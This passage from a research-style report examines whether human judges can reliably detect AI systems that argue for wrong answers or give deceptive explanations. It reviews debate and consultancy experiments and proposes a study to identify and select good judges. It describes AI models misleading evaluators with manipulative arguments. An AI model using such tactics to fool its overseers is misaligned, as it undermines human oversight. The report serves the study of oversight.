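where *k* is the share of answers the judge knows and *m* is the model's accuracy on those questions. Here it is 6 points. If the model improves to 95%, it shrinks to 1 point, and at no stage has the judge evaluated an argument.

A judge who seems good at detecting manipulation may therefore just know more of the answers. Suppose Asha and Ben take a consultancy test in which the AI system argues for the wrong answer half the time, and both believe it unless they already know the answer. Asha knows 10% of the answers and scores 55%. Ben knows 40% and scores 70%. A developer would hire Ben based on these scores, but both would score 50% on questions that neither can answer.

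The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. They may have asked more when a question was hard, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The pattern was also absent in a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed. Prior knowledge can't have helped much there, yet people with the model still did better than the model alone.

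### Two experiments on questions few people could answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of their paper, describes the first in detail. Each of 192 people answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and answered again. On their own they were right 55% of the time, so few of them knew much about these subjects. After talking to the model they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had first read its arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

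The second experiment gave people better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to look up. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

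After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many treated the lack of contrary evidence as support. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

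The freelancers' scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points. Chance alone would produce about 6 points if each answer were an independent draw, so the scores show no sign of unusually good judges. But people who nearly always defer to the same AI system will get similar scores whatever their ability, so the experiment could easily have missed such judges.

Experience in law, medicine or artificial languages did not significantly predict how much confidence people placed in the correct answers. This is only weak evidence against knowledge as an explanation, because the analysis estimated a single effect for each kind of experience across all four subjects. If lawyers did better only on the legal questions, their results on surgery and Lojban would have diluted the effect.

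### Prior beliefs

A prior belief can lead a judge to accept a weak argument that fits it or reject a strong one that does not. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They answered first alone, then again after a debate or a consultancy, in which the consultant was wrong about half the time.

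| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate helped both groups equally. Consultancy seems to have misled the mainstream judges and helped the sceptics, but the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.70, 95% interval 0.42 to 1.10).

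When a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, sceptics kept the right answer 61% of the time and mainstream judges 39%. When the judge was wrong at first and the consultant was right, sceptics changed their minds almost as often as mainstream judges did (72% and 78%), so stubbornness alone does not explain the difference. However, these figures come from small subgroups of 40 to 76 sessions, and each person contributed several sessions.

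The sceptics may have differed from the other group because they were warier of confident advice, rather than because of their beliefs about COVID-19. The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views had little bearing on these particular claims.

Research on news provides much more data. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true. Their average sensitivity was 1.19, far above the 0.20 for judging human liars. The table shows how several factors changed sensitivity and the tendency to call a headline true. A negative number in the last column means more suspicion.

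| Factor | Change in sensitivity | Change in tendency to say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| More analytic thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Republican instead of Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| More education | +0.07 (unclear) | +0.10 |
| Headline fits the person's politics | +0.10 (unclear) | +0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | +0.16 (unclear) | +1.03 |

The sizes are not all comparable, because the factors have different scales. "Unclear" means that the researchers could not rule out zero.

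People were readier to believe headlines that suited their politics, but they were not clearly better or worse at telling true ones from false ones. Prior beliefs therefore seem to affect mostly the criterion. This is still a problem for RLHF, because a judge who accepts one side's claims more readily than the other's will reward one-sided answers. Sultan and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that people may also be more familiar with headlines that suit their politics. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, people also believe false claims more readily when they come from a politically congenial source.

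The choice of headlines may explain part of the gap between Republicans and Democrats, because false news tends to favour conservative positions and true news tends to favour liberal ones.

### Analytic thinking

Analytic thinking here means checking a first answer instead of accepting it. Researchers usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the answer is second.

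Scores on this test of cognitive reflection were strongly related to sensitivity in the headline experiments. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports a similar link for both cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking, but finds no link with people's threshold for accepting a claim. Sultan and colleagues, however, found that high scorers were also more suspicious.

The evidence is weaker when an AI system argues for the false claim. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated 20 statements before and after an AI system gave its verdict. For about half of the participants, it also gave a reason. Half of the feedback was deceptive, and good cognitive reflection did not reliably protect people from it. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, accuracy correlated weakly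 with numeracy (0.25) and with skill at formal logic puzzles (0.15), and did not correlate significantly with cognitive reflection. But each person answered only four questions, so luck would hide all but a strong relationship.

The difference may arise because people judging a bare headline have to come up with their own reasons, while an AI explanation provides them. Careful thinkers may also be good at defending what they already believe. In the headline data, the effect of political fit was somewhat larger among people with high reflection scores. Sultan and colleagues advise caution, however, because the effect was small and some large studies have not found it.

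Mislabelled items could also weaken the results. Danry and colleagues print an example in which the explanation labelled deceptive is that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, which is true. The error may be only in the printed table, but if it is also in the data, anyone who knew the facts lost marks.

It is also unclear what the reflection test measures. Someone who tries hard on trick questions will probably try hard on headlines in the same session, so part of the relationship may reflect effort that day rather than a stable trait.

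### Familiarity with language models

People who often use language models may know that the models invent quotations and contradict themselves, and so know what to check. This knowledge seemed to help the freelancers who recognised AI-written articles. There is less evidence on whether it helps people detect misleading arguments.

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) reports an early test using a quiz game called RAMAI. Players could see hints written by the language model Llama 2, some of which argued for a wrong answer. Visitors to an event attended mostly by high-school students played 266 games, and visitors to a machine-learning conference played 48. Players followed 33% of the misleading hints. The conference group rejected slightly more of them, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and 48 games are too few to rule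 out a useful advantage. Age, gender and education made no significant difference either.

The researchers counted a manipulation as "detected" whenever a player chose an answer other than the hinted one. A player who knew the answer would therefore get credit for detecting manipulation, just as Ben would.

Skill at questioning a model is easier to see in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. This looks like skill, but the researchers doubt that it would work on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

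They also had GPT-3.5 imitate each person's way of questioning on new questions. The best person's method raised its accuracy from 75% to about 85%. That person's conversations were unusually long, which may simply have given the model more chances to correct itself. Luck may also have contributed, since this was the best result out of 192.

### Trust in AI

A judge who expects an AI system to be right has less reason to check it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in an apparently unrelated survey, so the AI's mistakes could not have caused the scepticism.

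If enough of the suggestions were wrong, the sceptics could still have been more accurate simply because they were more suspicious. Danry and colleagues found that low trust did not reliably protect people from deceptive explanations, but they measured trust after the task, when people's answers could reflect how the AI had just behaved.

Trust also changes quickly, so it is partly a temporary state rather than a stable trait. In RAMAI, players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints followed later hints more often and were worse at rejecting misleading ones. Both effects were about 7 percentage points for each standard deviation in the share of truthful hints. A change in criterion would produce both effects.

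Knowledge could also explain some of this. When players answered without asking for a hint, the game sometimes challenged them with a hint for a different answer. If their answer was right, that hint was always misleading. Players who knew more therefore saw more misleading hints, and they also had less trouble rejecting them. These challenges probably explain why 55% of all hints shown were misleading, compared with only 37.5% of the hints players asked for.

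### Effort, time and incentives

Judges may also differ because some work harder. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected. The extra work made them look more gullible without changing their ability.

Paying people for accuracy has not helped much. Bonuses had no consistent effect in that experiment. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the prospect of £6 made no difference, but the bonus depended on whether an AI system could profit from imitating the person's questions, and nobody earned it. Their second experiment is a more relevant comparison because later recruits could earn $15 for each correct answer. Those without the AI-written list scored 74%, the same as earlier recruits who had no such bonus, but the instructions had also changed, so this is only suggestive. Bonuses can't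 improve accuracy much if people are already trying or don't know how to find the answer.

Extra time has similar limits. After twenty minutes of research per question, the freelancers were no more accurate than GPT-4, partly because they used the time to look for confirmation.

Effort may still explain large differences between groups. In the headline experiments, sensitivity was 0.60 higher among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk than among those recruited through Lucid, another platform, which is a larger gap than the one between Republicans and Democrats. Sultan and colleagues suggest that engagement, experience with similar tasks and the platforms' quality control may all contribute. A developer who compares judges from two suppliers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in ability.

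### What to select for and what to change

A predictor can be useful for selecting judges even if it doesn't cause their performance. If judges from one platform reliably do better, a developer can recruit there without knowing why. Demographic predictors look less promising. More education did not clearly improve sensitivity to false headlines, and the review *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia* found no single demographic profile that consistently identified susceptible people.

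Even a psychological trait that does predict accuracy may help little in selecting judges. Suppose numeracy has a correlation of 0.25 with judges' true accuracy, and true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. People in the top tenth for numeracy average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so hiring them would raise accuracy by 0.25 × 1.75 × 5, or about 2 points. A 100-item test of the task itself, with the reliability of 0.51 calculated earlier, would have a correlation of about 0.71 with true accuracy, so hiring the top tenth of scorers would raise accuracy by about 6 points. Questionnaires and puzzles are therefore better for initial screening than for final selection.

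Causes that vary with the situation are a poor basis for selecting judges, but developers can change some of them. A developer can make it as easy to reject an answer as to accept it, and can tell judges how often a model is wrong. Giving judges this error rate will mostly shift their criterion for rejecting answers. Teaching them about a subject helps only within that subject. Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises may be a more general skill to teach. Danry and colleagues found that people gave less credence to deceptive explanations that were logically invalid, but they did not test whether teaching logic would help.

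Changing the procedure may reduce confirmation bias. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both answers were more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a developer could make ordinary judges harder to mislead without having to find exceptional ones.

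## How an experiment could identify the reliable judges

To find people who are reliably good at catching manipulation, researchers would have to test the same judges many times on varied material, then check whether the judges' ranking holds on new material. Most of the experiments described so far had other aims. A 2023 study of debate is a useful model because each judge handled many cases and the researchers estimated how much the judges differed.

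### Debates about science fiction

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people at New York University act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team, six belonged to the research team and one was a master's student. In each debate, the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a long science-fiction story, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to end the debate.

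The researchers wanted to compare debate with consultancy, not one judge with another. Consultants defended the right answer half the time. In some sessions, GPT-4 argued in place of a person.

They also fitted a statistical model that gave each judge a general skill level plus an adjustment for each procedure. The last column below shows the model's estimates as percentages. About two-thirds of judges should have a true accuracy within the range shown.

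| Procedure | Sessions | Accuracy | Estimated range of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 79% to 90% |
| Consultancy by a person | 96 | 74% | 60% to 86% |
| Debate between AI systems | 87 | 78% | 60% to 90% |
| Consultancy by an AI system | 76 | 80% | 52% to 97% |

For debates between people, the range implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, the same as in the main worked example earlier.

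The much wider range for AI consultancy is harder to trust. It comes from only about four sessions per judge, and Michael and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Judges also met regularly to share strategies, such as asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, because its training might lead it to reveal the right answer while arguing for the wrong one. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Some of the apparent differences in skill may therefore reflect which judges had learned these strategies, which would stop working on a model better at deceiving.

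The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. If they judged 18 each, someone with the average accuracy of 84% would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect record. One perfect record in the group would be unremarkable, but two are harder to explain by luck. Luck probably still helped, because some of the official answers were doubtful. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, though they thought it might be higher.

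Judges also rarely faced the same cases. The average question came up in only about 1.5 human debates, so a judge's good record could reflect easy questions or strong honest debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence well. A study would have to show judges the same arguments to rank them fairly.

### Choosing the questions

The main part of the proposed experiment would ask 400 people to read 400 short arguments each, 100 in each of four subjects, and decide whether the answer argued for is right. AI systems would write all the arguments. At three minutes per argument, the work would take each person about 20 hours, split into two rounds several weeks apart.

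*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for the questions in a debate experiment. Most of them also suit a test of individual judges.

| Criterion | How the proposed study could meet it |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the right answer | Use questions on which specialists agree |
| The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the truth beforehand | Keep questions that laypeople get right about half the time without help |
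| The debaters know more than the judge | Give the AI system a source that the judge cannot read in full |
| A complete proof would not fit into the debate | Use long sources and short arguments |
| The judge can check some facts | Mark genuine quotations |
| There are no accidental giveaways, or "tells" | Show finished texts and match their length and layout |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters are available | Have AI systems write the arguments |
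| The questions target known biases (optional) | Choose tactics that exploit particular biases |
| The tasks are realistic (ideally) | Include subjects such as law and medicine |

Some of these criteria conflict. A question needs a definite answer that isn't obvious, and realistic questions are the hardest to supply in bulk. Irving and Askell suggest having experts debate in front of laypeople, counting hobbies, sports and local customs as expertise, which makes suitable questions easier to find. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) brings together nine existing sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and college-level questions with images. Its judges were AI models, so the question sets are more useful here than the results.

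The tells Irving and Askell describe are mostly human ones, such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a lie. Michael and colleagues hid the timing by showing judges each round's arguments only after both sides had submitted them. AI systems have their own tells, such as the deceptive copy's more frequent hedging in the game *RogueAI*. Before the study, researchers could train a simple classifier on features such as word count and hedging. If it can separate the manipulative texts from the honest ones, so can a judge who has learned nothing about manipulation. The exception is a tactic such as verbosity, where the length is the manipulation, and some of the honest texts should then be long too.

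The manipulative arguments also have to be persuasive. Irving and Askell care about how judges do against debaters who have learned to win, and catching a clumsy liar is little evidence of that. Researchers could write several versions of each argument and keep the one that misleads the most people in a pilot. This would exaggerate how dangerous the tactic is in general, but the experiment only needs to compare judges.

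### Four versions of each question

Each question would come with four arguments. Suppose the question is whether the captain in a story sank his ship by accident or on purpose, and the right answer is on purpose.

- **Right and honest:** the argument quotes the scene in which the captain opens the valves.
- **Right and manipulative:** it quotes the same scene, but adds that only a careless reader could doubt the conclusion.
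- **Wrong and honest:** it quotes the storm and a sailor who believed it was an accident, and admits that the captain was near the valves.
- **Wrong and manipulative:** it makes the same case and adds the remark about careless readers.

Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates also paired manipulation with both right and wrong answers. The honest argument for a wrong answer is the hardest to write, because the source has to contain real evidence that points the wrong way. It is also essential, because without it a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting anything manipulative.

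Nobody can judge two versions of the same question independently, so each judge would see one version of each question, picked at random. With 400 judges, about 100 would see each version. Each judge should also get only one question about any story, a rule that Michael and colleagues used to keep judges from carrying information from one debate to the next.

Fixed texts don't test how well judges ask questions. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge had failed to draw out key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A smaller part of the experiment could let judges question an AI system live, but then each judge would face a slightly different test.

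### Scoring judges and paying them

The verdicts give two scores, correctness and resistance. Researchers can estimate resistance by comparing how often a judge accepts manipulative and honest arguments.

Resistance to manipulation is harder to measure than overall accuracy. Over 400 arguments, chance shifts a judge's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, but it shifts the difference between their accuracy on 200 manipulative arguments and on 200 honest ones by about 5 points. If people's true susceptibility has a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the variance in the measured difference will be due to chance.

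Recognition needs a separate test, because asking about manipulation puts judges on their guard. After their last verdict, judges would read 100 more arguments, half of them manipulative, on new questions. The instructions could follow *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which had annotators label language models' answers as deceptive, not deceptive or unclear, and state their confidence in each label. The researchers told them that a wrong or biased answer is not necessarily deceptive, that a technically true one can be, and that they should not guess at intent. A scale of suspicion would suit this test better than those three labels, because it gives a usable answer for every item. Leaving this test until the end means it cannot show whether recognition is stable over time.

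Subject knowledge can look like skill at judging, as it did for Ben in the earlier example. Fictional stories are a good control because judges usually start with little idea of the answer. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% before reading any arguments. In law or medicine, judges could also state a probability before they read the argument, and the analysis could adjust for it. Committing to a first answer may make people defend it, so the researchers should ask for this initial probability on only some questions and check whether asking changes the verdicts.

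For payment, Michael and colleagues' scoring rule is a good basis. A judge's score for a session was

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the time penalty, a judge who says 50% scores −1. One who gives the right answer 90% scores −0.15, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.3. Someone who is really 70% sure gets the best average score by saying 70%, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

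Michael and colleagues used the scores for a leaderboard and paid judges by the hour, whatever their scores. The proposed study would add a bonus based on the score, but drop the time penalty and limit the loss from any one answer. Bonuses have done little to improve accuracy in earlier experiments, but they would make it harder to attribute a low score to indifference.

Judges should not learn their results until the experiment ends. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every session because they wanted the judges to become as good as possible. In a study of lasting differences between judges, this feedback would make scores depend on how fast judges learn as well as on their ability.

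The experiment would take 400 people about 10,000 hours in total, including the recognition test. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be $200,000 before bonuses, less than half of what Lambert says a smaller contract for human preference data might cost.

### The statistical model

Researchers could calculate a d′ for each judge in each subject and then compare these scores. *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* argues against this two-step approach, which often needs corrections for judges who got everything right or wrong. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend fitting one mixed-effects model to all the individual verdicts. Such a model combines fixed averages with differences between people or between items.

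For judge *j*, argument *i* and domain *k* (for now, the subject), the model could be

$$z(P_{ijk}) = -c_j + x_i\,(\delta_k + u_j + v_{jk}) + w_i$$

Here *P* is the probability that the judge accepts the answer argued for, and *z* is the same function as in the formula for d′. The other terms are as follows.

- $c_j$ is the judge's criterion. A judge with a high value needs more convincing, whether the answer is right or wrong.
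- $x_i$ is +½ if the answer is right and −½ if it is wrong.
- $\delta_k$ is the average sensitivity of all judges in that domain.
- $u_j$ is the judge term, which shows how far this person's sensitivity is above or below average in every domain.
- $v_{jk}$ is the judge-by-domain term, the part of this person's advantage or disadvantage that exists only in domain *k*.
- $w_i$ is the item term. Some arguments are convincing to almost everyone, and this stops a judge from looking bad for having met them.

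For example, if average sensitivity in law is 0.5 and a judge has a *u* of 0.2 and a *v* for law of 0.1, the judge's sensitivity in law is 0.8. With a neutral criterion and ordinary arguments, this judge would be right about 66% of the time.

The model treats the values of *u* as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's standard deviation, $\sigma_u$, from all the judges' verdicts together. It does the same for *v* and *w*. *Bayesian generalized linear mixed effects models for deception detection analyses*, an earlier version of Zloteanu and Vuorre's tutorial, calls differences between judges and between senders "a principal source of spurious findings". In this experiment, an AI argument takes the place of the sender.

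Measuring resistance to manipulation requires one more term in the model, $M_i(\gamma + r_j)$, where $M_i$ is 1 for manipulative arguments and 0 for honest ones. Here $\gamma$ is how strongly manipulation pushes judges towards acceptance on average, and $r_j$ is how far judge *j* departs from that average. Ideally $\gamma + r_j$ is zero, meaning that manipulation doesn't affect the judge's decisions. A judge with a negative total rejects answers because of how someone argued for them, and would reject right answers too.

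The first equation applies unchanged to the recognition test if *P* is the probability that a judge flags an argument and *x* is +½ for manipulative arguments.

### Does the ability carry over?

Suppose the study finds large differences between judges. Developers still need to know whether someone who excels at catching one AI system's fake statistics in legal arguments will also catch another's flattery in medical ones. The study should therefore treat carry-over as its main question. If the judge-by-domain differences are about equally large in every domain, the correlation between judges' true sensitivities in any two domains is

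$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

A value of 1 means the judges rank in the same order in every domain, and 0 means a judge's ability in one domain doesn't predict their ability in another.

Changing only the subject, the AI system or the tactic would make judges' ability look more general than it is, because each of the three can have its own judge-by-domain term. Suppose general ability has a variance of 0.10, and the terms for subject, system and tactic have variances of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. The correlation between judges' abilities in two settings is then 0.16/0.20 = 0.8 if only the subject differs, but 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 if all three differ.

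In the first round, judges would assess 200 arguments in three subjects. In the second, they would assess 100 new arguments in those subjects, then 100 in a fourth subject, written by an unfamiliar AI system using unfamiliar tactics. The researchers would publish their method for ranking the judges before the second round. Results in the original subjects would show whether the ranking lasts for several weeks, and results in the fourth would show whether it also holds for a new subject, AI system and set of tactics. The statistical model could include a term for each judge in each round, to account for periods when a judge does unusually well or badly.

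Older research on lie detection suggests that judges' scores may be stable on one set of items but not on another. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) reports five experiments in which students judged videos in sessions a week apart. Their performance was highly reliable when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed. When they rated adults who gave true or made-up accounts, their scores on the two versions of the test were not significantly correlated. The researchers tested whether the liars' age, the interview style or the kind of scenario explained the contrast, and none did.

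More encouragingly, *The ability to detect deceit generalizes across different types* (1997) found that people who were good at detecting one kind of high-stakes lie tended to be good at detecting another. Its preferred explanation is that both kinds produced emotional clues. Ability was also related to spotting very brief facial expressions, which written AI output lacks. Ability may carry over when the same clues are present, which would fit the case of the expert on AI-written articles whose accuracy collapsed when a new model began using contractions and slang.

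Michael and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.26 between judges' skill in human debate and in AI consultancy. This is very weak evidence, both because there were so few sessions and because of how they built their model. They used human debate as the reference point and gave it no adjustment of its own, which meant assuming that any skill there also applied to the other procedures.

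### How much carry-over is enough

A correlation justifies selection if the selected judges do enough better on new tasks to repay the cost of finding them. With a standard deviation of 5 points in true accuracy, a first round of 200 arguments would have a reliability of about 0.67. Hiring the top tenth would then raise accuracy in the new setting by about

$$1.75 \times \sqrt{0.67} \times \rho \times 5 \approx 7.2\rho$$

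percentage points, where ρ is now the correlation between true ability in the first round and in the new setting. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2 points, 0.5 gives 3.6, and 0.8 gives almost 6.

The gain from selecting judges should be compared with the gains from cheaper measures. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people scored 4 points higher if they first read arguments for both answers. Michael and colleagues' judges scored 10 points higher in human debate than in human consultancy. A developer could combine these measures with selection, but if money is limited, selection looks hard to justify when the correlation is much below 0.5. If judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, the gain from selection at least doubles, and a correlation of 0.25 might be enough.

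With 400 judges, the study could estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.15. It could also check the gain directly by comparing the 40 best judges from the first round with everyone else on the new subject. The average for those 40 judges would typically be off by about one point, so a real gain of 3 or 4 points should be detectable.

### Questions without known answers

Even perfect carry-over in this study would not show that a filter for good judges works on questions without known answers, because the study includes none. Those are the questions where the filter is most needed, since, as Irving and Askell point out, a developer with a source of truth could simply train the model on it.

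Questions with known answers may require different skills from questions without them. A judge who ranks first by checking quotations carefully may have no advantage on a question that no quotation can settle, such as whether a safety plan will work on an AI system that does not exist yet.

Researchers can test part of this worry, because they can know the answer to a question that the judge can't check. They could randomly choose half of the arguments and remove the marks that show which quotations are genuine. If the same people still do best, their advantage doesn't depend on that kind of checking. But if researchers remove too much, skill can't matter. Irving and Askell give the example of a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw, where the judge has no way to tell who is right.

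Researchers could also rank judges on easy questions and test how well the ranking predicts their results on harder ones. If the correlation falls slowly as the questions get harder, from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.5, researchers can reasonably expect the top-ranked judges to keep some advantage on questions slightly harder than those tested. If it drops quickly to 0.2, choosing judges by this ranking is probably useless where developers need it.

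Questions that nobody can answer yet would be a stronger test. An AI system could argue for each possible result of a medical trial that is still running, judges could give their verdicts, and the researchers could score them when the trial ends. Nobody could give away the right answer while writing or choosing the arguments, because nobody would know it. Superforecasters proved themselves similarly, by staying accurate for years on questions about the future. But such a test is slow, and it still covers only questions that events will eventually settle.

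Irving and Askell expect comparisons between procedures to generalise better than absolute figures, and the same may be true of judges. An 80% accuracy rate among selected judges is little guide to their accuracy on harder questions, but if they beat randomly chosen judges at every level of difficulty tested, they are more likely to beat them on harder questions too.

Moral and political questions are the worst case, because no later event will show who was right. A filter on judges could favour people with particular values, and nobody could correct for it. Irving and Askell warn that any filter needs careful scrutiny for such bias. They would rather stop AI systems from pretending to answer questions that people cannot judge reliably.

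## Choosing judges

AI developers already screen the people they hire as judges, but the best-documented screens measure agreement with the developer more than skill at catching errors or manipulation.

### How OpenAI chose judges for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from the demonstrations and comparisons of about 40 contractors. The appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI picked them from a larger pool:

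1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. Candidates wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

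The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two tests and a rating of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively.

The first three tests reward candidates for matching the researchers' opinions. This was deliberate, since the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this approach "extension", because the judges extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider.

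On questions of fact, a candidate's agreement with the researchers measures accuracy only to the extent that the researchers' own answers are correct. Suppose the researchers believe fake statistics and get 20% of the test items wrong. A candidate who answers every item correctly will agree with them on only 80% of the items, and will score lower than a candidate who makes exactly the same mistakes they did.

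Screening did not make the judges agree more with each other, either. Screened judges agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that took no screening test agreed 77.3%. Neither figure measures accuracy. OpenAI also told judges to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, which could have cancelled out any skill at catching falsehoods.

Other developers also selected for agreement. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers picking high-agreement "super raters", quite different from the superjudges Irving and Askell hoped to find. According to Coyne, Anthropic in 2022 instead chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with its models, and did not filter them for agreement. This approach avoids rewarding conformity but doesn't test accuracy.

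### What developers and suppliers disclose now

These early papers may be a poor guide to current practice. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families and found few details about how developers select and train judges. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors added nothing on the subject. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, outside platforms recruit and manage the workers.

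OpenAI has disclosed more about the experts who help test its finished models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI systems do professional work, used experts with at least four years' experience in their occupation and an average of 14. They also had to pass a video interview, background check, training course and quiz. These requirements select for subject knowledge, which should help experts spot factual errors in their field. But the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, partly because they also judged matters of taste such as style and layout.

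Some smaller projects still test candidates on the task itself. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, kept only candidates who agreed often enough with expert labels. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle value dilemmas, required a master's degree, a score of at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book exam, and close agreement with experts on 50 items. Agreement with experts can show accuracy only if the question has a correct answer. A value dilemma may not have one, in which case candidates pass by sharing the experts' values.

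With only fifty items, luck also has a large effect on who passes. *D2VBench* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It sets the pass mark at 0.75, which means agreeing on 87.5% of items if there are two equally common answers. A candidate whose long-run kappa is 0.65 would still pass about one time in five.

Companies that supply judges to AI developers rely heavily on interviews. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that candidates face a video interview run by an AI avatar, which assesses their answers, pacing and "ums". One supplier, Mercor, claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that Mercor's jobs pay an average of $105 an hour, and that "generalists" who look for errors in AI output earn $50.

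A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the people accepted are good judges. Suppose interview scores correlate at 0.1 with true judging accuracy, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. Hiring the top 2% of scorers would then raise average accuracy by only about 1.2 points.

### Hidden test items

A more direct method is to mix items with known answers into a judge's ordinary work. If judges can't tell which items are tests, their scores reflect everyday effort, and spreading the tests over many days averages out the effects of temporary states such as fatigue. But results accumulate slowly. If 5% of items are tests, a judge has to give 7,800 verdicts to complete the 390 test items needed for a reliability of 0.8 in the earlier worked example.

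The known answers can also be wrong. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, warn that "gold labels", the answers a project treats as correct, are subject to the same human uncertainty as other labels. A manipulation test has a further problem if the developer builds it from manipulative answers that its staff noticed, because it will leave out the kinds of manipulation they missed.

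Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the manipulation in their detective-story debates, but a test built this way covers only tactics that someone thought to plant.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate judges' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors. The method assumes that judges who usually agree with the others are probably accurate. Giving those judges more weight improves the estimated answers, which improves the estimates of each judge's accuracy.

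Suppose five judges label eight outputs as manipulative (M) or honest (H):

| Output | Grace | Hugo | Iris | Karl | Lena | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | H | M | M | M |
| 2 | M | M | M | H | M | M |
| 3 | M | M | M | M | H | M |
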